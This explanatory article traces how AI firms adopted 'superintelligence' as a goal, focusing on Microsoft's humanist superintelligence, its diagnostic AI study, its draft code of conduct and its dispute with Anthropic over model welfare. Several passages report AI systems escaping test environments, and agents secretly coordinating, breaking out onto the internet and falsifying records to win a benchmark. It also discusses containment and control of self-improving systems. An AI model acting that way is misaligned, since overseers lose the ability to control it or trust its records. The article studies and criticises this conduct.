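# Microsoft AI's "humanist superintelligence" and the spread of the word "superintelligence" among AI firms in 2025

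## What "superintelligence" meant, and which firms adopted the word

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. For decades the idea mainly interested philosophers, computer scientists and people worried about AI's long-term risks. In 2023 AI companies began using the word for their own work, and in 2025 several used it in team names and public statements of what they meant to build. Microsoft did so on 6 November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a superintelligence team and a goal he called "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very advanced AI that has limited scope and autonomy and always serves people.

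### The older meaning

The statistician I. J. Good described superintelligence under another name in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and much of the later worry about superintelligence starts from this argument.

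The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its usual definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field, and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he applied the word to any intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". The 1998 definition left open how a superintelligence might be built, for example from computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. It excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

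Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a less demanding standard than superintelligence, usually means AI that matches human performance across most or all cognitive tasks, though *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026). Both AGI and superintelligence require ability across a wide range of tasks, but AGI requires only rough parity with people, while Good and Bostrom required superintelligence to far surpass the cleverest of them. Writers often blur the two terms, which causes much confusion according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

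*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes how far a system should exceed human ability to count as artificial superintelligence, or ASI. It places AGI at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, whereas an ASI must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. This standard is higher than Bostrom's, which compared superintelligence with individual brains. In the paper's example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, and perhaps ten times faster. The example limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited tools could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem. The definition excludes AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and AlphaGo,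 which plays the board game Go, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

These definitions raise the questions of how far above people a superintelligent system is supposed to be, over what range of tasks, and with how much autonomy. Good and Bostrom both meant a system far above the best people at nearly everything. Neither wrote autonomy into his definition, so a machine that did nothing until instructed could satisfy both. OpenAI made autonomy part of its definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes an earlier Google DeepMind framework, "Levels of AGI", which grades performance, generality and autonomy separately. Under that framework, a narrow system can reach the superhuman level without being general. Separating the three helps in reading company statements, which tend to be specific about one and vague about the others.

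### OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI took up the word as a warning in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). The post announced a team that would work out how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team, which had a four-year deadline and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. They wrote that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and that nobody yet knew how to control it. Existing training methods rely on people to judge what a system does, which stops working once the system is much smarter than they are.

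In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever explained that they had written "superintelligence" rather than "AGI" "to stress a much higher capability level". They did not know how fast the technology would develop, so they preferred to prepare for the harder case. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that AGI in OpenAI's announcement meant doing well on a wide range of cognitive tasks, as humans do. OpenAI's usage of "superintelligence" in 2023 was therefore close to Bostrom's. Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence "seems far off now", although it might arrive within the decade.

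Both men left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. A month later, as Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. The founders said the company had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They also said superintelligence was "within reach", less than a year after Sutskever had put his name to a statement that called it "far off". They promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They did not define superintelligence or specify a level of capability, range of tasks or degree of autonomy by which an outsider could tell that the product was finished.

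Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made superintelligence the company's stated aim in two essays on his personal blog. In "Reflections" (January 2025) he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood, and was beginning to look past it to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He did not define that sense, but described tools that would speed up scientific discovery well beyond what people manage alone, and so bring abundance. In "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025) he wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that OpenAI was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. Once researchers had solved the alignment problem (making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what people want), he wanted the technology to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. *Pathways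 to AGI* (2026) describes Altman's growing preference for "superintelligence" over "AGI" as the most telling sign of a wider shift in AI developers' stated goals.

### Meta's "personal superintelligence"

Meta applied the word to its whole AI operation, including the teams working on its ordinary AI products. On 30 June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff in a memo that he was bringing the company's AI work together as Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) includes extracts from the memo. The new organisation combined the existing foundations and product teams and FAIR, Meta's long-standing research group, with a new lab for the next generation of models.

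Alexandr Wang, who had led Scale AI, a start-up that labels training data, joined to run it as Meta's first chief AI officer, as part of a $14.3 billion deal between the two companies. Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub, took charge of AI products and applied research. Zuckerberg also named eleven researchers he had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that Meta would build towards "personal superintelligence for everyone". Goldman noted that the word has no agreed formal definition, and Zuckerberg offered none in the passages she quoted.

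Zuckerberg made the case publicly a month later, on 30 July, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of about 600 words. He thought superintelligence was near because Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement slow but undeniable, and gave no example. Most of the letter describes how people would use superintelligence. Everyone would have one that helps them reach their goals, make things, have adventures and be a better friend, and they would use it largely through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. Zuckerberg contrasted this with the aims of unnamed "others in the industry", who he said wanted to direct superintelligence centrally "towards automating all valuable work" and leave humanity to live on a dole.

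Zuckerberg's letter overstated the contrast, at least with OpenAI. OpenAI's definition of AGI is based on economically valuable work, but it measures capability and doesn't specify who directs the system, and Altman had called for wide distribution seven weeks earlier. Zuckerberg did make clear that users would decide what the system was for and could use it for whatever tasks they wanted. He did not say how much better than a good assistant a personal superintelligence would have to be.

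On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a letter about ten times as long as his 2025 one. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, counted 6,542 words, including 55 uses of "superintelligence". The letter again promised to give the technology to individuals, and it turned his earlier objection to automation into a slogan, "Invention, not automation". The main addition was a theory of safety, with "balance of power" as the foundation of everything else. In 2025 Zuckerberg had written only a few sentences about safety, saying that Meta would be rigorous about new risks.

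Zuckerberg argued that because people hold different values and make different trade-offs, no single system can serve all of them at once. A lone superintelligence would have to favour some people over others, however well its makers meant, so he concluded that a "singular benevolent superintelligence" cannot exist. In his view, safety must come from spreading the capability so widely that people, businesses and their AI agents hold one another in check. For example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would become fairer than they are today. PPC Land objected that he left out the case in between, where everybody has some access and a few have much more. Meta's own plan points to that case, because Zuckerberg intends to offer a free version and auction extra computing power.

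He also gave alignment a narrower meaning. Most labs, he wrote, use it to enforce a centralised set of values, whereas Meta wants each agent to share its user's goals within legal and safety limits. He argued that billions of people will only adopt agents they trust, so mass adoption would show that Meta had solved alignment to individuals' interests. This is the weakest step in the letter, because people can trust a product whose faults they cannot see, and OpenAI had argued in 2023 that humans could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

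Zuckerberg went well beyond the "glimpses" of self-improvement he had described the year before. He wrote that any lab that refuses to let its AI direct substantial computing power towards improving itself will fall behind, but that a system that learned to get a hundred times as much intelligence from each unit of power might come to outweigh everyone else combined. He proposed that Meta and other firms build enough capacity to keep up in self-improvement while still devoting the large majority of computing power to people's own goals. He accepted that an AI engaged in improving itself is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". So alongside the obedient personal agent, he allows for systems with a great deal of autonomy, provided that they never hold most of the power.

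The word's meaning broadened as firms adopted it. Zuckerberg wrote of "a cybersecurity superintelligence" and "a superintelligent learning assistant", which are systems for a single field or purpose. His present-day examples of the personal agent include one that monitors his sleep and plans baking recipes for his daughter. Elsewhere in the letter, he uses "superintelligence" for something that could overpower the rest of the world, which is much closer to what Good and Bostrom meant.

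Some of the changes were practical. In 2025 Zuckerberg had said Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open source", meaning which models it would let outsiders download and run. In 2026 he said Meta would resume releasing some open-source models "soon", but he didn't name any. He gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. He also proposed that leading labs give the government versions of new models that are still in training, so that officials could secure critical systems early without delaying the public release.

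### SoftBank, Alibaba and the start-ups

Two large Asian companies adopted the longer form, "artificial superintelligence". Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that it would be ten thousand times as clever as people and might arrive within about ten years. A year later he said he wanted SoftBank to become the leading platform provider for it. Son was unusual in giving a number, though there is no unit for measuring it. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese firm Alibaba, said at the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself and surpass them. For Wu, AGI was only a starting point, and the last stage was the goal. Both men used the term for intelligence far above the human level, as the older definition did. Wu added autonomy, since his final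 stage depends on systems that develop themselves.

Some start-ups instead applied the word to a single field. Harmonic, whose founders include Vlad Tenev of the trading app Robinhood, pursues "mathematical superintelligence" with models that write proofs a computer can check line by line. Lila Sciences pursues "scientific superintelligence" by connecting AI to automated laboratories. Microsoft itself had written of "medical superintelligence" some months before Suleyman's announcement. The general term is domain-specific superintelligence, meaning performance far above human level in one field. Such a system may well meet Bostrom's standard for level of performance, but not his standard for breadth. In mathematics, a proof checker makes part of the claim unusually easy to test. Genewein and colleagues would put a system that excelled only at mathematics in the same class as AlphaFold. Science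 is a much wider field than protein structure, and the line between narrow and general systems is harder to draw there.

### Firms that preferred other terms

Several leading developers had similar ambitions but used different words. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2024 that he disliked "AGI" for its science-fiction baggage and would say "powerful AI" instead. He described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. That description covers level, range and autonomy, and is more demanding than some of the goals other firms called superintelligence.

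Amazon's AI lab in San Francisco chose the term "useful general intelligence", emphasizing agents that can reliably do everyday work on a computer. Google DeepMind kept the term "AGI". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper by its researchers, proposes a new way to track that progress by comparing AI systems with people across a list of cognitive abilities. Genewein and colleagues, also at DeepMind, reserved "superintelligence" for what might come after AGI.

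## Suleyman's definition of humanist superintelligence and his argument for it

### The announcement and the OpenAI contract

Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team in an essay on Microsoft AI's website, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), and said he would lead it. He had co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and later the start-up Inflection. He joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI products, including the Copilot assistant. Karén Simonyan, who came with him from Inflection, became the team's chief scientist. Suleyman told Axios, in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, that it would be "a good year or two" before the team produced frontier models, which are among the most capable in the world.

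The announcement came nine days after Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the old agreement barred Microsoft from its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train, measured roughly by the number of calculations involved. The ban was due to run until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. Microsoft could still build smaller models, and early in 2025 Suleyman described a strategy of playing "a very tight second", three to six months behind OpenAI.

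The new terms, which Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October, allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. A computing limit still applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared that AGI existed, but the limit was far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, though it later agreed to make that licence non-exclusive (Microsoft, 2026).

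Suleyman wanted Microsoft to be self-sufficient. Windows Central's *OpenAI may have just handed Microsoft the keys to the AI kingdom* quotes him as saying this meant training "frontier models of all scales" with its own data and computing power. The new contract let Microsoft compete in general-purpose models just when Suleyman was describing a more limited goal.

### The definition, part by part

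Suleyman's essay defines humanist superintelligence (HSI) as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities" that always work in the service of people. This part of the definition requires a "subordinate, controllable" system and puts human interests ahead of any research agenda. It doesn't specify how capable the system must be or whose interests count when people disagree. The latter problem is central to Zuckerberg's 2026 letter.

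The other parts of the definition concern design. HSI is "problem-oriented", meaning that developers start from a particular need, such as diagnosing disease or storing energy, instead of trying to beat people at everything. It also tends "towards the domain specific", a phrase that leaves room for exceptions. Its autonomy is limited. The essay rules out an unbounded system with "high degrees of autonomy" but does not specify how long a system may work unsupervised or which decisions need a person's approval. Microsoft addressed conduct more directly in a code it published in 2026.

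Suleyman's wording varied. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), a shorter version for the commentary site Project Syndicate, he wrote that "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence", which is firmer than "tend towards". He also promised to avoid "at all costs" an unbounded entity with "total autonomy". This promise rules out less, though it sounds stricter, because a system could have a great deal of autonomy without total autonomy. In his statement on the team's own page, *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025), he did not mention domains and promised the "safest, most capable systems". The page advertises jobs in pre-training and post-training, the two main stages of building a general-purpose language model.

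The essay also contains a second idea of superintelligence, close to Bostrom's. Suleyman describes a system capable of open-ended "learning to learn", which would probably keep improving until it went "far beyond human-level performance across all conceivable activities". He calls it more valuable than anything people have ever known. A month later he told Bloomberg (2025) that the industry used the word to mean something that could learn any new task and outperform all humans combined, a standard that a medical system would not meet, however good it was.

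The two ideas are consistent if Suleyman is describing what other firms want and offering HSI as a substitute. He writes of looking for "an altogether alternative form" of superintelligence, and he said in Reuters' *Microsoft launches 'superintelligence' team targeting medical diagnosis to start* (2025) that Microsoft was not chasing an "infinitely capable generalist". On that reading, though, HSI is not superintelligence as he defines the word, and his praise of superintelligence in the essay is for a system that Microsoft does not intend to build.

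### The argument

Suleyman does not lay out his case formally, but it rests on three premises:

1. Nobody can yet guarantee the containment or alignment of a general system that keeps improving itself.
2. Domain-specific systems pose less severe containment and alignment problems.
3. Domain-specific systems would still bring almost all the benefits of AI.

He concludes that developers should build domain-specific systems, at least until someone can show that the general kind is safe.

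Suleyman uses "containment" to mean keeping a system secure and under control, and "alignment" to mean making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. A system that keeps changing would need both "constantly, in perpetuity". Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to do the same, because one failure anywhere could be enough to cause harm. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer about how to do this, and he invites readers to rebut him.

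The claim that nobody can guarantee control is the best supported of the three, and OpenAI had conceded it in 2023. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't show how likely a disaster is, so a developer who thinks the risk is small could accept this claim and continue development. Suleyman's argument also depends on the view that the possible harm is too great to accept without proof of safety. He took that view in the Bloomberg interview, where he called containment and alignment "red lines".

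Microsoft's own plans raise another problem for the argument. On the day the essay appeared, Suleyman told Axios that performance gains would come from "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to produce better AI systems, and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". A month later he told Bloomberg that the risk increases when systems can set their own goals, improve their own code and act autonomously. He expected all three capabilities to emerge within five or perhaps ten years. He saw no sign of systems improving themselves yet, although Zuckerberg had reported "glimpses" of it that July. Microsoft was therefore pursuing a capability that, according to Suleyman, makes a system harder to contain. The two positions would be compatible if people reviewed every improvement before it took effect, but Suleyman did not say in either interview that Microsoft would require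 this.

### Medical diagnosis as the example

Suleyman's main evidence for domain-specific systems is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which Microsoft presented in June 2025 in King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. In November, Suleyman told Reuters that the company had a "line of sight to medical superintelligence in the next two to three years", though it still needed breakthroughs.

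*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which Suleyman co-authored, tested MAI-DxO on 304 consecutive cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive. The diagnostician, a doctor or an AI system, began with a few sentences about the patient and had to ask for everything else from a language model with access to the full case file. If the diagnostician ordered a test that the published case did not include, the language model invented a plausible result, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. Another model graded the final diagnosis and counted it as correct if any error would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged.

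MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates it after each finding. Another chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth pushes for cheaper tests, and the last checks the panel's work for errors. The panel debates, then questions the patient, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis.

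In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got it right for $795.

The table gives the main results from Nori and colleagues. Costs cover tests and a charge of $300 for each visit to a doctor.

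| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Suleyman overstates these results in his essay. He gives MAI-DxO's accuracy as 85% and says that human doctors "max out at about 20%" and need many more expensive tests. The doctors averaged 20%, and the best of them reached 41%. The version of MAI-DxO that scored 85.5% cost more than twice as much per case as the doctors. The budget version was about 80% accurate and cost about a fifth less than the doctors.

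The 21 doctors were also all generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience, and they could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, since they might have found the published answers. In ordinary practice they could look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI systems' reported scores covered all 304. This difference did not favour the AI systems, which tended to score higher on those 56. The study shows a large advantage over generalists working alone on very hard cases. It does not show how MAI-DxO would do in an ordinary clinic, because every patient in the set had a serious condition and Nori and colleagues could not measure how often it would find disease in healthy people. Suleyman told Bloomberg in December 2025 that clinical trials would follow soon. The results were still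 under external peer review in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward 'Medical Superintelligence' in Healthcare*.

The study is even weaker as evidence for narrow AI. The o3 model is general-purpose, and it scored 78.6% with only a short prompt. Adding a single panel without a budget cut costs by 40%, but the 3.3-percentage-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Combining several panels produced a significant gain. The orchestrator helped weaker models more, but the best model had most of its diagnostic skill before Microsoft added anything specific to medicine. Nori and colleagues themselves attribute the superhuman performance to breadth, because frontier models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth.

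MAI-DxO can only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, and then the case ends. That makes it easier to control than a system with open-ended goals and access to the internet. But somebody first had to build o3, which can do many other things, and restricting its job in one product does not contain it elsewhere. If the best medical system always needs the best general model, Microsoft must either build such models and face the control problem it hoped to avoid, or keep buying them from firms that do.

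Suleyman told Reuters that specialist models could be superhuman while posing "virtually no existential risk whatsoever", and gave the examples of designing molecules and improving battery storage. The claim is plausible for a specialised model like AlphaFold, but even a narrow system can do serious harm if misused. One that excels at designing medicines might also help someone design a poison, even if it lacks broad abilities and autonomy.

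### The companion and the size of the benefits

The first application in Suleyman's essay is "an AI companion for everyone". It would help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported, and it would adapt lessons to every student. A companion that can teach chemistry, plan a trip and help someone through a bad week needs to be good at nearly everything, so it is not domain-specific in any useful sense. It looks much like Meta's personal superintelligence, and it would fit Suleyman's definition only if he limited its autonomy.

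Those limits were already under pressure. In the Bloomberg interview, Suleyman described an experimental Copilot feature that opens browser tabs, clicks buttons and makes purchases. It sometimes bought the wrong thing, but he considered it "quite safe" because it always asked permission before its next action. He was "pretty certain" that within a year people would do their Christmas shopping with an autonomous agent. An agent that asks before every action is easier to supervise but saves its user less work, so customers will want it to ask less often as it improves.

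The companion also bears on the claim that limited systems would bring "almost all the benefits of AI". Suleyman offers no estimate to support this, and his very broad list of benefits includes fusion power, new materials, better supply chains and personal tuition. He also links AI to Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's ambition to raise global economic growth to 10% a year. Specialist systems might deliver some of the listed benefits one at a time, but growth on that scale would probably require AI to do a large part of the world's work. In Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025), Suleyman said developers would have to give up some capability so that people could stay in control, and called this "a very tough tradeoff". He did not say how much they would have to give up, which is the main thing a reader needs to know to judge the claim.

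### Many services or one agent

Researchers had argued about limited AI for years before Suleyman's essay, and some of their work makes a better case for it than he does. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that advanced AI could be many services, each with a bounded task, instead of one agent pursuing its own goals. Together the services could eventually do almost anything people want done. Developing new services also consists of tasks, which AI could gradually automate. AI would still improve AI, but it would do so in the research process, and the finished products would stay fixed until their developers updated them.

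This gives Suleyman a way to pursue self-improvement without building a system that rewrites itself. It also explains how a product can be narrow when the model underneath is not. In Drexler's example, a translation system benefits from knowing history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is to turn one text into another and then stop. Training it for quality and efficiency would direct that knowledge towards translating, so even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead it to plan or scheme. MAI-DxO likewise applies broad knowledge to a narrow task. Drexler later applied the idea to large language models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, treating general intelligence as something that flexible systems of services could have collectively.

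Drexler's services would together be general enough to supply the full range of benefits, which is a larger ambition than a handful of domain-specific systems. He thought the approach would still leave dangers, since services could empower criminals, produce addictive products and make it easier to build a dangerous agent. But he thought few people would have good reason to build such an agent, because services could do the same work.

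The writer Gwern Branwen had argued the opposite in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool that only advises is slow and expensive to use because a person must read its advice and act on it, so firms that let the system act for itself will tend to beat those that don't. Branwen added that agents become more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own actions can choose what data to collect and what to compute, and so learns more from the same resources. If so, limiting a system's autonomy makes it less capable as well as slower.

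Events since then have mostly supported Branwen's view. A commenter on *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled that in June 2020 someone took only weeks to connect OpenAI's language model to a command line and try to make it run by itself. OpenAI later gave its models tools to write code and browse the web. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that developers may not be able to keep AI systems docile, because training a system to solve harder problems also tends to make it more driven. During one test, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a fault that was blocking its task.

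Drexler had a partial answer to the economic argument. He accepted that competition would push people to hand over fast tactical decisions to AI, in markets or in battle, but thought they would keep strategic ones, where the stakes are higher and there is time to weigh advice. Albergotti also suggested a commercial reason for restraint. Microsoft sells mainly to businesses, which he thought would be content with average intelligence if it came with "superhuman reliability". Both points make it more likely that some customers will pay for controllable systems, but they don't give rivals a reason to stop building systems that aren't controllable.

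Suleyman concedes in his essay that there is a "collective action problem", in which less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. The concession is serious because he had already argued that containment works only if everyone takes part. Microsoft could keep all its own systems within limits and still face an uncontrolled one built by someone else. Suleyman calls for coordination between companies and governments, and offers openness about Microsoft's plans as a start. He proposes no treaty, law or inspection scheme that would bind a competitor.

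## What Microsoft did under the humanist name in 2026

### The draft code of conduct

Suleyman's 2025 essay called for a "subordinate, controllable" system but did not describe how such a system should behave. Microsoft addressed this in detail on 14 September 2026, when it published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* and invited public comment for six weeks. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that recent hacking campaigns by AI agents "prove that there's no time to waste".

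*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the draft's rules on human control. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown. It must not disguise the record of its actions or hide information from human auditors. When it works by itself, it needs an agreed stopping condition, and once it reaches that point it may not continue or restart without new authorisation from a person. It should also have no more access to a computer system than the task requires. Under the draft, models are to communicate in ways people can understand and make no claim to consciousness. Woollacott lists the draft's more usual prohibitions, which include helping with biological or nuclear weapons and carrying out cyberattacks.

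The stopping condition is the closest Microsoft has come to defining "limited autonomy." It could be an hour or a month away, so the rule requires permission but sets no maximum time. This is looser than the 2025 essay seemed to promise, but a customer could test it.

Under the draft, a model is also subordinate first to the code itself, then to the policies of "operators", the organisations that build products on MAI models, and then to the preferences of users. If a bank's policy conflicts with what its customer wants, the model should follow the bank, unless the code forbids it. Meta's Zuckerberg, by contrast, wants each agent to share its user's goals within legal and safety limits. Under Microsoft's draft, web pages, files and other AI systems have no authority by default. This is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read.

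A model must fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. This trades capability for control. Hennis warns customers that a model that refuses to finish a job may be working as designed.

The code covers the MAI models, including when other companies deploy them, but not other developers' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. It would therefore not apply to OpenAI's o3, which did most of the diagnostic work in Suleyman's main example of a safe, specialised system. A customer using one of Microsoft's AI products would need to know which model produced a response to tell whether the code applied.

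Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train its models. It planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use that to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft calls the draft a "north star", and it does not guarantee how present models behave or change anyone's legal or contractual obligations. A customer who caught a model hiding its actions would therefore have to seek a remedy under a contract or the law. Still, Suleyman had promised in 2025 to be open about Microsoft's plans, and publishing rules this specific for outsiders to criticise partly kept that promise.

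### The dispute over model welfare

The rule about consciousness reflects a view Suleyman set out in an August 2025 essay. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), he wrote that AI should not claim to have feelings or "trigger human empathy circuits" by saying that it suffers. Two days after the draft code appeared, Suleyman (2026) used this argument against Anthropic in *A warning about 'model welfare'*.

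Suleyman was criticizing the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. In it, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests matter morally, and considers the question "live enough to warrant caution". Suleyman objects that this is circular: Anthropic trains Claude on a text that treats its moral status as uncertain, Claude then expresses the same uncertainty, and people take this as a sign that it may have moral status. He also objects that Anthropic encourages human-like traits, so Claude will naturally seem to have a self that deserves protection. And he thinks consciousness probably depends on biology, because it evolved to help living things stay alive.

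Suleyman's main concern is control. He argues that controlling something more capable than all of humanity would be hard, and "may well be impossible" if the system believes it has rights. He cites about 1,200 AI agents that were told to get the highest possible score on a benchmark. They set up a hidden message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and falsified their records. Suleyman asks readers to imagine that these agents had also believed they were unfairly imprisoned. The incident is good evidence that control is difficult, but weaker evidence against model welfare, because by his own account the agents were pursuing a benchmark score and didn't need to believe they had rights to do any of this.

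Anthropic's position is more cautious than the word "welfare" may suggest. In a passage of the constitution quoted by Fortune (2026), the company says it wants neither to overstate the likelihood that Claude is a moral patient "nor dismiss it out of hand". Anthropic explained in *Exploring model welfare* (2025) that it took up the question because models can now communicate, plan, solve problems and pursue goals, as people do. That argument doesn't rely on what Claude says about itself, so the charge of circularity doesn't refute it. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for a machine because it expects Claude, which learned from human text, to reason with human concepts by default.

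The constitution gives its highest priority to safety, which here means that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down. Anthropic and Microsoft largely agree on that point but differ over refusal. The constitution says Claude should feel free to refuse to help Anthropic, acting as a "conscientious objector". Suleyman considers that phrase "deeply loaded", according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that Claude can refuse even Anthropic's instructions if it judges them sufficiently unethical.

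Microsoft's draft also requires refusals, but bases them on the code, whereas Anthropic leaves more to Claude's own ethical judgement. Suleyman reasonably argues that this makes a model's behaviour harder to predict. The argument for judgement is that no set of rules will cover every harmful instruction.

Suleyman is right that Claude's statements about its inner life are poor evidence, since Anthropic trained it on a text about the subject. But Microsoft's rule has the same problem, because a model trained not to claim consciousness won't claim it, whether or not it is conscious. He is also more certain than his evidence allows. His essay opens by stating that AIs are not conscious, then accepts that the science "is not settled" and that consciousness "may" arise only in living systems. In December he told a Fortune conference that only something with a biological pain network can suffer,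 as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*. When the interviewer mentioned research that found patterns inside models that work something like pain, Suleyman replied that they had no manifestation in biology. If he defines suffering as biological, no finding about a computer could change his mind.

His claim about control does not depend on any of this. Training a model to think it may have interests could make it harder to control, whether or not it has any. Researchers could test this by training otherwise similar models with and without such passages and comparing how they respond to correction and shutdown.

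Anthropic has acted on its uncertainty in limited ways. It let two Claude models end conversations in rare cases of persistent abuse, and in October 2026 it banned "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models. Asked whether Microsoft would do anything similar, Suleyman said "Not while I'm around", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the argument, as both an investor in Anthropic and a customer. Constantin notes that Suleyman said in June he wanted to "eliminate" what Microsoft pays for Anthropic's models.

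By November the dispute had widened to whether people should hand important decisions to AI at all. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought people should in many cases hand over authority to superintelligent systems once this was safe. Amodei had said he would want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions, though he also said people should stay in charge in many cases. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in favor of human control. An Anthropic spokesperson, responding to this wider debate and not to Suleyman's essay, said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine oversight.

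### The models Microsoft released

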